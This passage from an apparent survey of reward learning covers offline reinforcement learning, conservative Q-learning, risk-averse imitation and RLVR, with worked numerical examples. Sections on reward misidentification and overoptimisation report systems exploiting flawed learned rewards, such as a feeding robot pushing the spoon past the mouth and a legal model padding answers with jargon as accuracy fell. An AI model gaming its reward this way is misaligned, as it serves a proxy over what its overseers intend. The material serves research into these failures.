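The filled-in values also don't reflect what happens along the way. If a shortcut leads over a cliff, the robot never reaches the trusted state on the other side, so the states along the shortcut keep a value of zero. But if the shortcut leads through a flower bed, the robot does reach the trusted state, and LfCD-GRIP scores the states along the way as steady progress even though the robot tramples the flowers. The method can detect dangers that stop the robot from finishing, but it misses other harms unless the learned values at the far end reflect them.

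### Simulated tasks and a real arm

In the grid, LfCD-GRIP learned from one demonstration and reached the goal in 25.2 steps on average, while the demonstrator took 32. None of the methods Li and colleagues compared it with beat the demonstrator.

LfCD-GRIP's advantage was smaller in the maze. The demonstrator there could use only a tenth of the robot's acceleration and took 264 steps on average. The robot took about 100 steps with LfCD-GRIP and 113 with the earlier progress reward. The earlier reward probably did well because the robot could follow much the same path as the demonstrator at a higher speed. Giving zero reward to new states does the most harm when the better route goes through places the demonstrator didn't visit.

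LfCD-GRIP succeeded on every attempt in the maze, using only actions outside the demonstrator's range. An imitation method that matches the demonstrator's movements from state to state also used only actions outside that range, but it succeeded 51% of the time. Being free to act differently did not help much without a reward that showed which differences were useful.

Li and colleagues also simulated an arm that picked up or pushed objects, with demonstrators limited to a tenth or a twentieth of its range of movement. LfCD-GRIP finished sooner than the other methods in both tasks, and its advantage in pushing grew as they restricted the demonstrator more. LfCD-GRIP performed about as well as the other methods when the agent had no more freedom than the demonstrator.

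The method can be sensitive to its settings. In the grid, training the network on the demonstration for ten rounds instead of two lengthened the average route to 33.5 steps, worse than the demonstrator's. Running the network three times per state instead of five also lengthened the average route, to 29.5 steps.

Li and colleagues collected 550 joystick demonstrations in a simulator, trained there, and transferred the result to the real arm. The arm had to grasp a cube and lift it slightly, with its gripper always pointing down and the cube starting in one of three fixed positions. LfCD-GRIP took 12 seconds and behavioural cloning took 100, so LfCD-GRIP was a little over eight times as fast (the paper rounds this up to ten). This is good evidence that the shortcut works on real hardware, but the task was simple and any failed experiments happened in simulation.

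LfCD-GRIP can find new routes only to a known goal, because its reward measures distance to that goal. Li and colleagues list this as a limitation, and many things people want have no finished state that could serve as the goal.

### Joining two half-good routes

LfCD-GRIP must try a shortcut before scoring it, whereas offline reinforcement learning makes no trials. It starts from a fixed set of records, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state, and looks for a better policy than the one that produced them. One way to find such a policy is stitching, which means joining good parts of different trajectories.

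Suppose a delivery firm has records of two trips that cross the same bridge.

| Trip | Depot to bridge | Bridge to customer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 minutes | 10 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Tuesday | 9 minutes | 3 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Joined | 2 minutes | 3 minutes | 5 minutes |

A system that copies the drivers takes each road half the time and averages 12 minutes. Ranking the trips doesn't help, because they tie. A value-based method instead estimates $Q(s,a)$, the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterwards, by repeatedly applying

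$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where $s'$ is the next state. With a reward of −1 per minute and no discounting, the best road from the bridge is worth −3. Monday's road from the depot is therefore worth $-2-3=-5$, and Tuesday's is worth $-9-3=-12$. The system takes Monday's road to the bridge and Tuesday's road from there. Nobody has made this trip, but there is a record of every part of it.

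This is harder for a method that learns to reproduce whole sequences. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of Decision Transformer, which predicts actions from recorded sequences and the return they achieved. If no sequence contains the full combination, the model may not produce it reliably.

If there is also an alley from the depot that nobody has driven down, the network that estimates $Q$ still gives it some value. If that value happens to be −1, the system will choose the alley. Taking the maximum favours actions whose values are overestimated. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system would then drive down the alley and correct the error, but offline it can't try the alley, so the error remains.

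### Giving unseen actions low values

Conservative Q-learning, a method that Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, adds a term that pushes down the values of actions the system would like to take and pushes up the values of actions in the records. It minimises

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\beta}[Q(s,a)]\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{error in the update above})^2$$

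averaged over the recorded states. Here $\pi$ is the policy being learned, $\pi_\beta$ is the policy that produced the records, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the caution. For the two roads in the records, the pushes largely cancel when $\pi$ behaves like $\pi_\beta$. The alley gets only the downward push. Kumar and colleagues prove that if $\alpha$ is large enough, the value the method predicts for its policy is, with high probability, no higher than the true value. They also bound how much worse than $\pi_\beta$ the resulting policy can be, and the bound improves with more data.

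They show that the method in effect maximises the return estimated from the records, minus $\alpha$ times a charge for each state the policy visits:

$$D(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_\beta(a \mid s)} - 1\right)$$

At the depot, where the records split evenly between two roads, always taking the faster road has a penalty of $1/0.5 - 1 = 1$. The faster road saves seven minutes on each leg of the trip, so for any $\alpha$ up to 1.75 the system always takes it and arrives in 5 minutes. With $\alpha = 7$, the system is too cautious to make full use of what the records clearly show, so it takes the faster road only 62.5% of the time and averages 10.25 minutes.

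This penalty is harsher than a KL penalty. If only one driver in 100 took the faster road, the penalty for always taking it would be 99, while the KL divergence would be only 4.6 nats.

The penalty also depends on how rare an action is in the data, rather than on how little we know about it. A road that drivers took on 1,000 of 100,000 trips is thoroughly tested, but it gets the same penalty as a road they took on 1 of 100. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested conservative Q-learning on two simulated robots that learned from a mixture of expert and random behaviour, and found that it did worse as the share of random data increased. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also describes the method as too conservative, because it tends to underestimate values too much. A designer can compensate by lowering $\alpha$ as the amount of data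 grows, which the theory of Kumar and colleagues permits.

Kumar and colleagues report that methods that base the penalty on uncertainty had generally performed poorly offline, because they need very accurate uncertainty estimates. This is a serious practical problem for the view that caution should follow uncertainty. Although a penalty based on uncertainty would seem preferable, one based on a crude measure of rarity can work better when the uncertainty estimates are poor.

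Conservative Q-learning did well on tasks that require joining parts of different recorded attempts. In one set of tasks, a four-legged robot had to cross a maze using records of trips that each covered only part of a good route. The method got a normalised score of 61.2 in a medium-sized maze and 15.8 in a large one, while behavioural cloning and every earlier method in the comparison scored zero in both. These 2020 results varied a lot with the details of the method, and another version scored only 4.6 in the same medium-sized maze.

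### When the routes do not cross

The delivery example is easy because both trips cross the same bridge. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* that trajectories rarely meet in realistic tasks. An ant's path across a sheet of paper often crosses itself, but a fly's path through a room hardly ever does. To join two paths that only pass near each other, a system needs a way to identify when two different states are similar enough to treat alike.

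They tested this with simulated agents that carried boxes around a grid. The agents learned by practising, so the experiment tests joining in general, not the conservative offline version. In one task, the agents practised moving boxes between neighbouring quarters of the grid and then had to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter, which they could do by combining two familiar moves. Performance fell quickly as the number of boxes grew, even for methods that use the update above.

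The agents had trouble partly because they started the second move before finishing the first. An agent might carry one box towards the goal while others were still in the middle quarter, an arrangement it had never seen in training. A new combination of familiar steps can therefore lead to unfamiliar states. Bortkiewicz and colleagues also found that methods without the update could join experience, and that enlarging the network helped more than the choice between the two kinds of method. Much of the ability to join routes thus seems to come from how a network generalises, which is harder to inspect than an explicit link between routes.

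When joining works, the system reaches a demonstrated goal by a new route. This route departs less from the records than the diagonal path in Li and colleagues' grid, because each step is in the records and only the combination is new.

### Ranked records without a known reward

Conservative Q-learning assumes that each record includes a reward. *TROFI* instead uses T-REX to learn a reward from the ranked records, then labels the records with it. It then trains a policy offline with TD3+BC, which favours actions with high estimated value but penalises the squared distance from the recorded action. When run, the policy may still reach states outside the records.

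The tests covered 12 datasets from simulated robots and one from a video game. TROFI's normalised scores totalled 1,051.9, compared with 616.4 for behavioural cloning and 1,026.4 for TD3+BC with the true reward. It is surprising that the learned reward beat the true one. The paper attributes this to the learned reward making values easier to estimate. Rescaling the true reward improved results on one dataset, which fits this explanation.

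But the comparison also favoured TROFI, because its total uses whichever share of ranked trajectories worked best on each dataset. On the 12 robot datasets, that total is 1,017, compared with 992 using the true reward. If the same share is used for every dataset, TROFI's total is between 960 and 987 for the shares tested (5%, 10%, 50% and 100%). The learned reward therefore did nearly as well as the true one, but not better. That is still impressive, since 5% of one dataset was ten ranked trajectories.

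The rankings came from the true reward, not from people. Randomly swapping a fifth of the ranked trajectories lowered the score on one robot dataset only slightly, from 92.5 to 90.0, but human errors may be less random.

It is also hard to know how much of the success came from the reward. On the video game, TROFI scored 34.5, cloning scored 33.8, and TD3+BC with a constant reward scored 33.1. These scores are so close that they give almost no evidence about whether TROFI had learned what the designers wanted. The reward mattered far more on the robot datasets, where training with a constant reward gave a total score of only 436.

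On 12 further datasets in which a simulated hand used tools and moved objects, cloning scored a total of 706.6 and TROFI only 128.4. Training with the true reward did no better, scoring 124.0, so the problem seems to be the offline training rather than the ranking.

TROFI's gains come from making fewer mistakes than the average recorded trajectory, and perhaps from joining good parts of different trajectories. On one dataset of mediocre hopping trajectories, it scored 80.3, while behavior cloning scored 30.0. The penalty for departing from recorded actions keeps it from improving much further, so it loses most of the extrapolation that T-REX was designed to achieve.

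### Weighing the bad cases

None of these methods accounts for how much harm a wrong reward could cause. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) compares a car meeting an unknown object on the road with a robot vacuum cleaner meeting an unknown pattern on the floor. Both are uncertain, but only the car has much reason to slow down, because its mistake could do serious harm.

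Their method, BROIL, starts with many candidate rewards, weighted by how well each explains the demonstrations. For a policy $\pi$, let $\psi$ be its return, which varies from one candidate to another. BROIL then chooses the policy that maximises

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\psi] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.95}[\psi]$$

The first term is the average return over all candidates. The second, the conditional value at risk, is the average over the worst 5%. The designer chooses $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, with lower values for more dangerous tasks.

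Suppose that driving over the object is 4 points better than stopping under 95% of the candidates and 20 points worse under the other 5%. The average is $+2.8$, and the average over the worst 5% is $-20$. BROIL drives on only if $\lambda$ is above 0.88. If the vacuum cleaner gains 4 points under 95% of its candidates and loses only 2 under the other 5%, it carries on whenever $\lambda$ is above 0.35. A planner that considered only the worst candidate would stop in both cases.

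Brown and colleagues also propose measuring $\psi$ as the margin over the demonstrator instead of the policy's own return. Copying the demonstrator exactly gives a margin of zero under every candidate reward. With $\lambda = 0$, BROIL therefore departs from the demonstrator only if the new policy's average margin across the worst 5% of candidates is at least zero. This is almost a direct statement of the middle position, which is to improve on people where the change is an improvement under a broad range of plausible rewards, and otherwise do what they did.

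They tried both versions on a small grid with white and red cells. One demonstration reached the exit by crossing only white cells, so the cost of red cells was unclear. The agent also had to act from a corner the demonstrator never visited, where the shortest way out led through red. With $\lambda = 1$, it took the shortcut. With $\lambda = 0$, the version that measured the margin over the demonstrator avoided red completely. The version that measured the agent's own return still crossed one red cell, because white cells might also be costly, which made a long walk over them risky too. So even a very cautious agent may choose the unfamiliar option, depending on what it counts as a bad result.

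BROIL gives little protection against very unlikely disasters. If one candidate has a weight of one in a million and predicts a loss of 1,000 points, it lowers the average over the worst 5% by only 0.02. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent would give that candidate full weight if the agent's top set were large enough to include it. This makes the agent safer, but it is also why the agent may do so little. Brown and colleagues say that BROIL does not guarantee safety.

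The 2020 version computes exact solutions for problems with up to thousands of states. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to continuous states and actions, such as those of a robot arm. As with Bayesian REX, the candidate reward functions can differ only in how they use the features they are given.

In the grid, BROIL found a new route to a demonstrated goal. Its formula also allows new outcomes, such as a lifespan of 200 years, but with demonstrations only from ordinary lives, the candidate reward functions could assign different values to whatever makes such a long life different. If they did, a cautious setting would reject the change. If they assigned similar values, it might be because people's choices support those values, or because no feature captures what could go wrong.

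## Whether a learned reward stays right beyond its data

The case for extrapolation depends on the claim that a reward that fits people's judgements of familiar behaviour will usually be right about unfamiliar behaviour too. Conservatives doubt this. Researchers can test it in simulation by defining a true reward, hiding it from the learner, and then using it to check how well the learned reward worked.

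### Accurate rewards that led to bad behaviour

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) ran this test on three simulated robots. One, Reacher, is a two-jointed arm that has to bring its tip to a target. The other two help a patient, one by feeding them with a spoon and one by scratching an itch on their arm.

For each task, Tien and colleagues trained an expert on the true reward and recorded it with varying amounts of random action, as D-REX does. They formed all 52,326 possible pairs from 324 recordings and used the true reward to label the better recording in each pair without error. A network learned a reward from these comparisons, and reinforcement learning then optimised a policy for it. They tested the learned reward's accuracy on 1,770 comparisons between 60 other recordings.

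| Task | Test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward | Learned reward's score for the first policy | Its score for the second policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% | 16.6 | 10.3 |

The last two columns show that in every task the learned reward gave the worse policy the higher score, so reinforcement learning was not at fault and a better optimiser would not have helped. The recordings also included the expert acting without noise, so the learned reward only had to avoid overrating worse behaviour, not identify behaviour better than its best example, as T-REX's rewards must.

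Tien and colleagues traced the feeding failure mainly to the spoon's position relative to the mouth. In most recordings the spoon approached from the front. Let $x$ be its position in centimetres, with zero at the mouth and negative numbers in front of the face. Ignoring the rest of the task, the true reward is $-\lvert x\rvert$, but the learned reward behaved more like $x$.

| Reward | 20 cm in front | 10 cm in front | At the mouth | 10 cm behind |
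|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, $-\lvert x\rvert$ | −20 | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| Learned, $x$ | −20 | −10 | 0 | 10 |

The two rewards are identical in front of the face, but the learned reward keeps rising past the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head and even behind it. This is the same ambiguity as the one between $r = v$ and $r = -\lvert v-3\rvert$ for the delivery robot.

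Reacher failed because the learned reward favoured fast rotation, which should not have mattered. Rotation speed was slightly correlated with high reward in the recordings, so the network gave it a small positive weight. The optimised arm folded up and spun far faster than in any recording, and so received a very high score. Yet the same learned reward had correctly scored a folded arm below one that reached the target.

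### Why test accuracy missed it

Test comparisons usually come from the same source as the training comparisons. Suppose 2% of the test comparisons involve a spoon behind the head. A learned reward that gets all of these wrong can still be 98% accurate. But if the optimised policy moves the spoon behind the head on every run, the reward is wrong about most of what the robot does. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, calls the difference between a reward's accuracy on the training distribution and on the optimised policy's behaviour the reward-model generalization gap.

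Tien and colleagues measured something similar with EPIC, a distance between reward functions that ignores harmless differences such as scale. A larger network's reward was closer to the true reward than a smaller network's on the states used for reward learning (0.210 against 0.233), but further from it on the states that optimisation led to (0.707 against 0.598). Adding noise to the comparisons had the same two effects. Both times, a designer who chose the reward that fit the training states better would have picked the worse one. In another test, rewards with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than rewards with 98.5%.

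These experiments show that the failure can happen, but they are a poor guide to how often it does, because Tien and colleagues chose the three tasks for exhibiting it. On HalfCheetah, the running robot that T-REX had also improved, the learned reward was roughly right once it had at least 7,140 comparisons. They explain that HalfCheetah's true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network received as an input. The feeding result also depends on the set-up. In a separate experiment, a reward given all the relevant information led to 97% success, but success fell to 4% when they hid some of that information, including what happened to the food. The robot then brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food.

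### What a known shortfall adds to a ranking

Kim and colleagues' counterexample to ranking methods shows that a learned reward can also be wrong about actions that are in the data. Suppose drivers can take road A, B or C, and only A is worth anything. One driver always takes A and another always takes C. Two more take B 99% of the time and A the rest. A firm correctly ranks the other three drivers above the one who takes C, but never compares those three with one another.

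Kim and colleagues require the rewards of the three roads to be non-negative and add up to 1. The Bradley-Terry model then fits the three comparisons as follows.

| Learned reward | Predicted chance that a B driver beats the C driver | Predicted chance that the A driver beats the C driver | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on A | 50% | 73% | 1.69 |
| Half on A, half on B | 62% | 62% | 1.42 |
| All on B | 73% | 50% | 1.33 |

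The best fit puts the whole reward on B, so a system that optimised it would always take a worthless road. The B drivers beat the C driver only because they occasionally take A, but a ranking does not show the margin. The total reward is fixed, so any reward for A reduces the reward for B, and two of the three comparisons favour B.

The example depends on leaving out one comparison. Adding a comparison between the A driver and a B driver would make A the highest-scoring road, and T-REX would normally include it because it draws its pairs from a complete ranking. Kim and colleagues' method also uses information that the ranking method lacks. It is given that the A driver's shortfall is zero, which is enough to identify A. The example therefore shows that correct but incomplete rankings can mislead, not that rankings generally fail.

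Their recovery results are more relevant to extrapolation. These rely on the declared limit on each demonstrator's shortfall, written $\epsilon$, and assume that the limits are loose enough not to exclude the correct rewards. One theorem then bounds the remaining error, meaning the furthest that the truly best policy can fall short of optimal under any reward that respects every limit:

$$\text{error} \le \lVert d - d^\star \rVert_1 + \epsilon$$

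$d$ is the share of time a demonstrator spends on each action in each state, and $d^\star$ is the same share for the best policy. A driver who takes A 90% of the time and B 10% has a shortfall of 0.1, so the bound is $0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3$. The theorem also covers mixtures of demonstrators, but it is useful only if some demonstrator or mixture is already close to the best policy.

Coverage can help when no demonstrator is close to optimal. Suppose one driver splits their trips equally between roads A and B, another splits them equally between A and C, and we know that each falls at most 0.5 short of the optimum. If B were worth 1 and the other roads nothing, the second driver would earn nothing and fall short by 1, so the method rejects this reward. It also rejects the reward that values only C, because the first driver would then fall short by 1. Of the three rewards that value a single road,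 only the correct one, which values A, remains.

Some mixed rewards also remain, such as two thirds on B and one third on C. Kim and colleagues therefore choose the reward under which the demonstrators most outperform a deliberately poor baseline. If the baseline picks roads at random, this choice puts the whole reward on A.

Their coverage theorem gives a general condition for excluding every reward with an error above some $\delta$. For each such reward, there must be a demonstrator whose limit is nearly exact under some correct reward and who trails the truly best policy by more under the wrong reward than under the correct one. That demonstrator's total shortfall under the wrong reward then exceeds the limit. The condition is demanding, and the three-road example doesn't meet it because, if B has all the reward, A earns nothing and no demonstrator can trail it.

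Unlike rankings, the limits also constrain the rewards of actions nobody has taken. If there were a fourth road, D, that neither driver had tried, a reward of 1 for D and 0 for the others would put both drivers 1 point below the best road, so the method would reject that reward. For the delivery robot, knowing that speed 3 is within one point of the best would rule out $r = v$, which puts speed 3 three points below the best. But knowing this requires already knowing a lot about speed 6. If D really were much better than the other roads, the declared limits would be wrong and the method would reject the correct reward.

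Kim and colleagues also tested the idea with a small language model on arithmetic problems that needed up to five tools. Each simulated demonstrator could use only one tool, so none demonstrated a correct answer to a problem that needed several. The learned model scored the correct answer above a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. A standard method that pooled the data averaged 32%, worse than guessing. This is modest evidence that a learned reward can correctly judge answers better than any in its data, provided the demonstrators between them have all the skills a problem needs.

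### Too much optimisation

Language models provide evidence at a larger scale. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how true reward changes as optimisation continues. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to define the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements of pairs of answers, then optimised language models against those smaller reward models.

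The learned reward went on rising, but the true reward rose and then fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The true reward gained was close to

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The first formula applies to generating $n$ answers and keeping the one with the highest learned reward, and the second applies to reinforcement learning. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.5 in the first formula, the true reward would peak at a divergence of 1 nat, which corresponds to choosing the best of about six answers. By 4 nats, or the best of about 150, the gain would be gone. Gao and colleagues proposed the first formula based on results with up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results with up to 60,000.

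Gao and colleagues mainly blame the fall on answers that are unlike the training data. For instance, longer answers may always be better in the training data but stop being better beyond some length. Ordinary noise in the learned reward would not explain the fall, because true reward can fall only if its relationship to the learned reward changes. If the learned reward were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, each extra point of learned reward would bring half a point of true reward, however far optimisation went.

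Later work has found the same pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the problem persists in those methods and when a system only selects among finished answers.

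Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but not by how much in general. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose a rule. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$ nats, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M, K\}}$$

Going from a thousand relevant comparisons to a million raises the supported divergence from about 7 nats to about 14, but raises the achievable gain by only about 40%. The test of the dependence on $M$ used a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The formula fitted well, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model. The results are much better evidence that gains grow slowly than that they follow this exact curve.

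The theory behind the rule assumes that each answer's reward is independent of the others, so comparisons contain no information about answers outside them and extrapolation is impossible. The rule's good fit gives reward conservatism some support, but Aouad and colleagues only reweighted or selected among answers that the starting model had already produced. They have not yet tested the rule with human preferences or by training a policy.

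True reward does not always rise before it falls. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) analyzes a model small enough to solve exactly. When the learned reward overrates rare bad outputs, true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67 and then drops to 0.40. When the largest error is on an output that is already common, true reward falls from the start.

Something similar may have happened in *Better Call Reward* (2026), which trained a legal reasoning model on an imperfect reward. Between training steps 15 and 45, the reward rose while accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%, at a divergence of less than 0.01 nats. By the end of training, 141 of 320 answers had gone from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right, and the answers contained more citations and legal jargon. This is a problem for advocates of conservatism too, because staying close to familiar behaviour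 gives little protection when the reward is wrong about that behaviour.

### Can better data fix it?

Extrapolators can reply that most of these rewards were learned from poor data. In the feeding task, success rose from 6% with 780 comparisons to 44% with 7,140 and 60% with 52,326. But success never exceeded 10% in Reacher or 2% in itch scratching. The feeding robot most needed recordings with the spoon behind the head, and more recordings from the same source would include few of these.

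Fresh comparisons of the system's own behaviour should help correct its reward, since that behaviour shows people where the reward is wrong. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the optimisation into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add $\beta d \ln k$ to the final true reward. Going from two rounds to four would therefore add as much as going from one to two. This assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances from each round add up.

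The feeding mistake would be obvious to anyone who saw it, yet behaviour stayed poor when Tien and colleagues added comparisons on ten new recordings in each of 50 rounds. Test error stayed very low. They call this a preliminary test, so it doesn't show that fresh feedback fails in general. A penalty for leaving the training data made behaviour worse, apparently because the agent also exploited errors in the network that estimated how far it had moved from that data.

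Which comparisons people make may matter more. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid tasks with misleading cues. In one, an agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water becomes calm when the agent stops, so a learned reward can favour calm water instead of reaching the goal. In their method, people rank the recordings that would most reduce uncertainty about the reward. In a version with lava, this method's average return was 17.7, compared with 8.7 for ordinary preference learning. Its average was higher in all six tasks, but with five runs each, the statistical support was modest. The recordings also came from a fixed set, so people could not rank behaviour that none of them contained.

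Another remedy is to remove irrelevant features. This greatly improved results on Reacher, because without joint speeds as an input the reward could not favour spinning. It did not help the feeding robot, whose mistake involved the spoon's position, which is relevant to the task. For itch scratching, Tien and colleagues got a large improvement by adding a feature for whether the robot had scratched successfully. Both improvements relied on the designer to supply much of what the reward was meant to learn.

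*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) updates the reward model using the policy's internal states as they change during training. In one of its examples, an ordinary reward model had learned to give high scores to apologies. Internal states may help detect when a policy starts exploiting such a pattern, but without new human judgements they add no evidence about what people want.

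### Tests that would settle it

A better test would train a reward on only poor and mediocre behaviour, then check how well it ranks behaviour better than any in its training data. Brown and colleagues did this for T-REX and found good agreement in five of eight games. The test must also check what the system does after optimising the reward, because that is where Tien and colleagues' rewards failed. It should include tasks with several competing aims as well as simple ones like running forward.

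The final score has to come from a measure independent of the learned reward. In a simulation, this can be the true reward. Outside simulation, a second reward model may share the first one's mistakes, and Gao and colleagues warn that human labellers sometimes choose what only appears to match their intent. For practical tasks, the designer could measure the result directly, for example by recording how much food the patient ate.

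Extrapolators would have a strong case if rewards learned from poor behaviour still ranked optimised behaviour correctly across many tasks, and if designers could tell in advance which rewards would do so. If success still depended on someone already knowing which features or unseen actions matter, that would favour the conservatives.

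## Whether conservatism caps performance at the human level

Learned rewards are often inaccurate outside their training data, but a system that stays close to human demonstrations may miss improvements that people would welcome. The board game Go is the best-known example of how large those improvements can be.

AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict the moves of strong human players and then improved by playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. In the second game, it surprised professional commentators with move 37. Its developers reportedly said that its model of human play gave this move a probability of about one in 10,000.

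Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. It started from random play, knowing only the rules, and learned from the results of games against itself. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, report that after three days of training AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0. They also trained a similar network on human games. That network predicted professionals' moves better but lost to AlphaGo Zero.

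### What a limit on distance would have allowed

A policy that always plays a move with a one-in-10,000 probability under the human model, such as AlphaGo's move 37, diverges from that model by $\ln 10{,}000$, or about 9.2 nats, on that move alone. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ that chose each move separately could have played move 37 at most 1% of the time. Under a KL penalty with coefficient $b$, and with all the other moves equally good, AlphaGo would have played it more than half the time only if its reward exceeded theirs by more than $9.2b$. If the move raised the chance of winning by 5 percentage points, $b$ would have had to be below about 0.0054.

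A limit on total KL divergence over a whole game would rule out strong play even without surprising moves, because consistently choosing common moves increases the divergence, as choosing novel ones does. Suppose a program always plays the move that people choose most often, and that half of them choose it in a typical position. Each move then adds $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, and 100 moves add 69 nats, more than three times the 20 nats that Cohen and colleagues allowed the teacher that learned to send empty replies.

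Pessimism about outcomes need not have the same drawback. If designers give Cohen and Hutter's agent the rules of Go, all its world-models predict the same board after each move, so it can choose a strange move once it has worked out that the move wins. An agent that had to learn the rules by watching games could not rule out a model in which a move nobody has played before loses at once, and with a high enough $\beta$ it would avoid such moves.

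Limiting how far these programs could depart from human play would have prevented much of what made them strong. Caution about uncertain outcomes might have hurt their performance little, because the outcomes were not very uncertain.

### New abilities or more reliable old ones

Language models also begin by imitating people. Developers then often improve them through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program compares the model's answer with a known solution or runs its code on tests. The reward is 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails. In 2025, researchers began to dispute whether RLVR teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

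Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, measured this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of solving it within $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A problem that the model solves 1% of the time scores 1% at pass@1 and 92% at pass@256. A higher pass@1 with the same pass@256 suggests that the model has become more reliable but can't solve more problems than before.

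Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but their starting models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. In one experiment, Yue and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

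| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, other problems | pass@256, other problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

A starting model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest, within its allotted attempts. The trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23.

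Lucky guesses could explain some of this. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. To check, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model had solved. In a school mathematics set, the starting model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The same pattern appeared in programming, where passing every test by luck is very unlikely. Their evidence that the starting model would readily have produced the trained model's reasoning is weaker, because it comes from only two AIME problems.

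The trained models stayed within these limits even though Yue and colleagues left the KL penalty out of their own training runs, as the earlier methods DAPO and Oat-Zero had. When they added a small penalty back, pass@1 hardly changed and pass@128 became much lower. The usual penalty does little to preserve variety because if a model solves a problem in two equally likely ways, dropping one raises the KL divergence by only 0.69 nats. However, *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that without a penalty the objective makes no reference to the starting model, so training can destroy abilities the model had.

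If the penalty did not cause the ceiling, a failure to explore probably did. Yue and colleagues contrast language with Go, where programs could start from random play and still find winning moves. There are vastly more possible texts than possible Go moves, and nearly all of them are nonsense. Training works only because the starting model already writes sensible answers, and answers that differ greatly from its usual ones rarely receive any reward.

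*The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training* (2026) proves a version of this for a family of problems with a hidden path. A learner that must always start from the beginning needs exponentially many attempts, because it cannot examine partial solutions that its starting model fails to reach. Suppose a solution needs ten unusual steps and the model takes each step with a probability of one in ten. It will write the whole solution once in ten billion attempts on average. If it could restart from a partial solution and recognise each correct step, about 100 attempts would be enough.

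Outside information can also help. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on a stronger model's solutions beat its starting model at every $k$. A designer who wants to exceed the starting model may therefore gain more from better examples than from a weaker penalty.

### Longer training with a moving reference

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argued in *ProRL* that the ceiling mostly appears in subjects where the starting model was already well trained, and that longer training can expand a model's abilities elsewhere. They kept the KL penalty but periodically replaced the reference policy with a copy of the current model.

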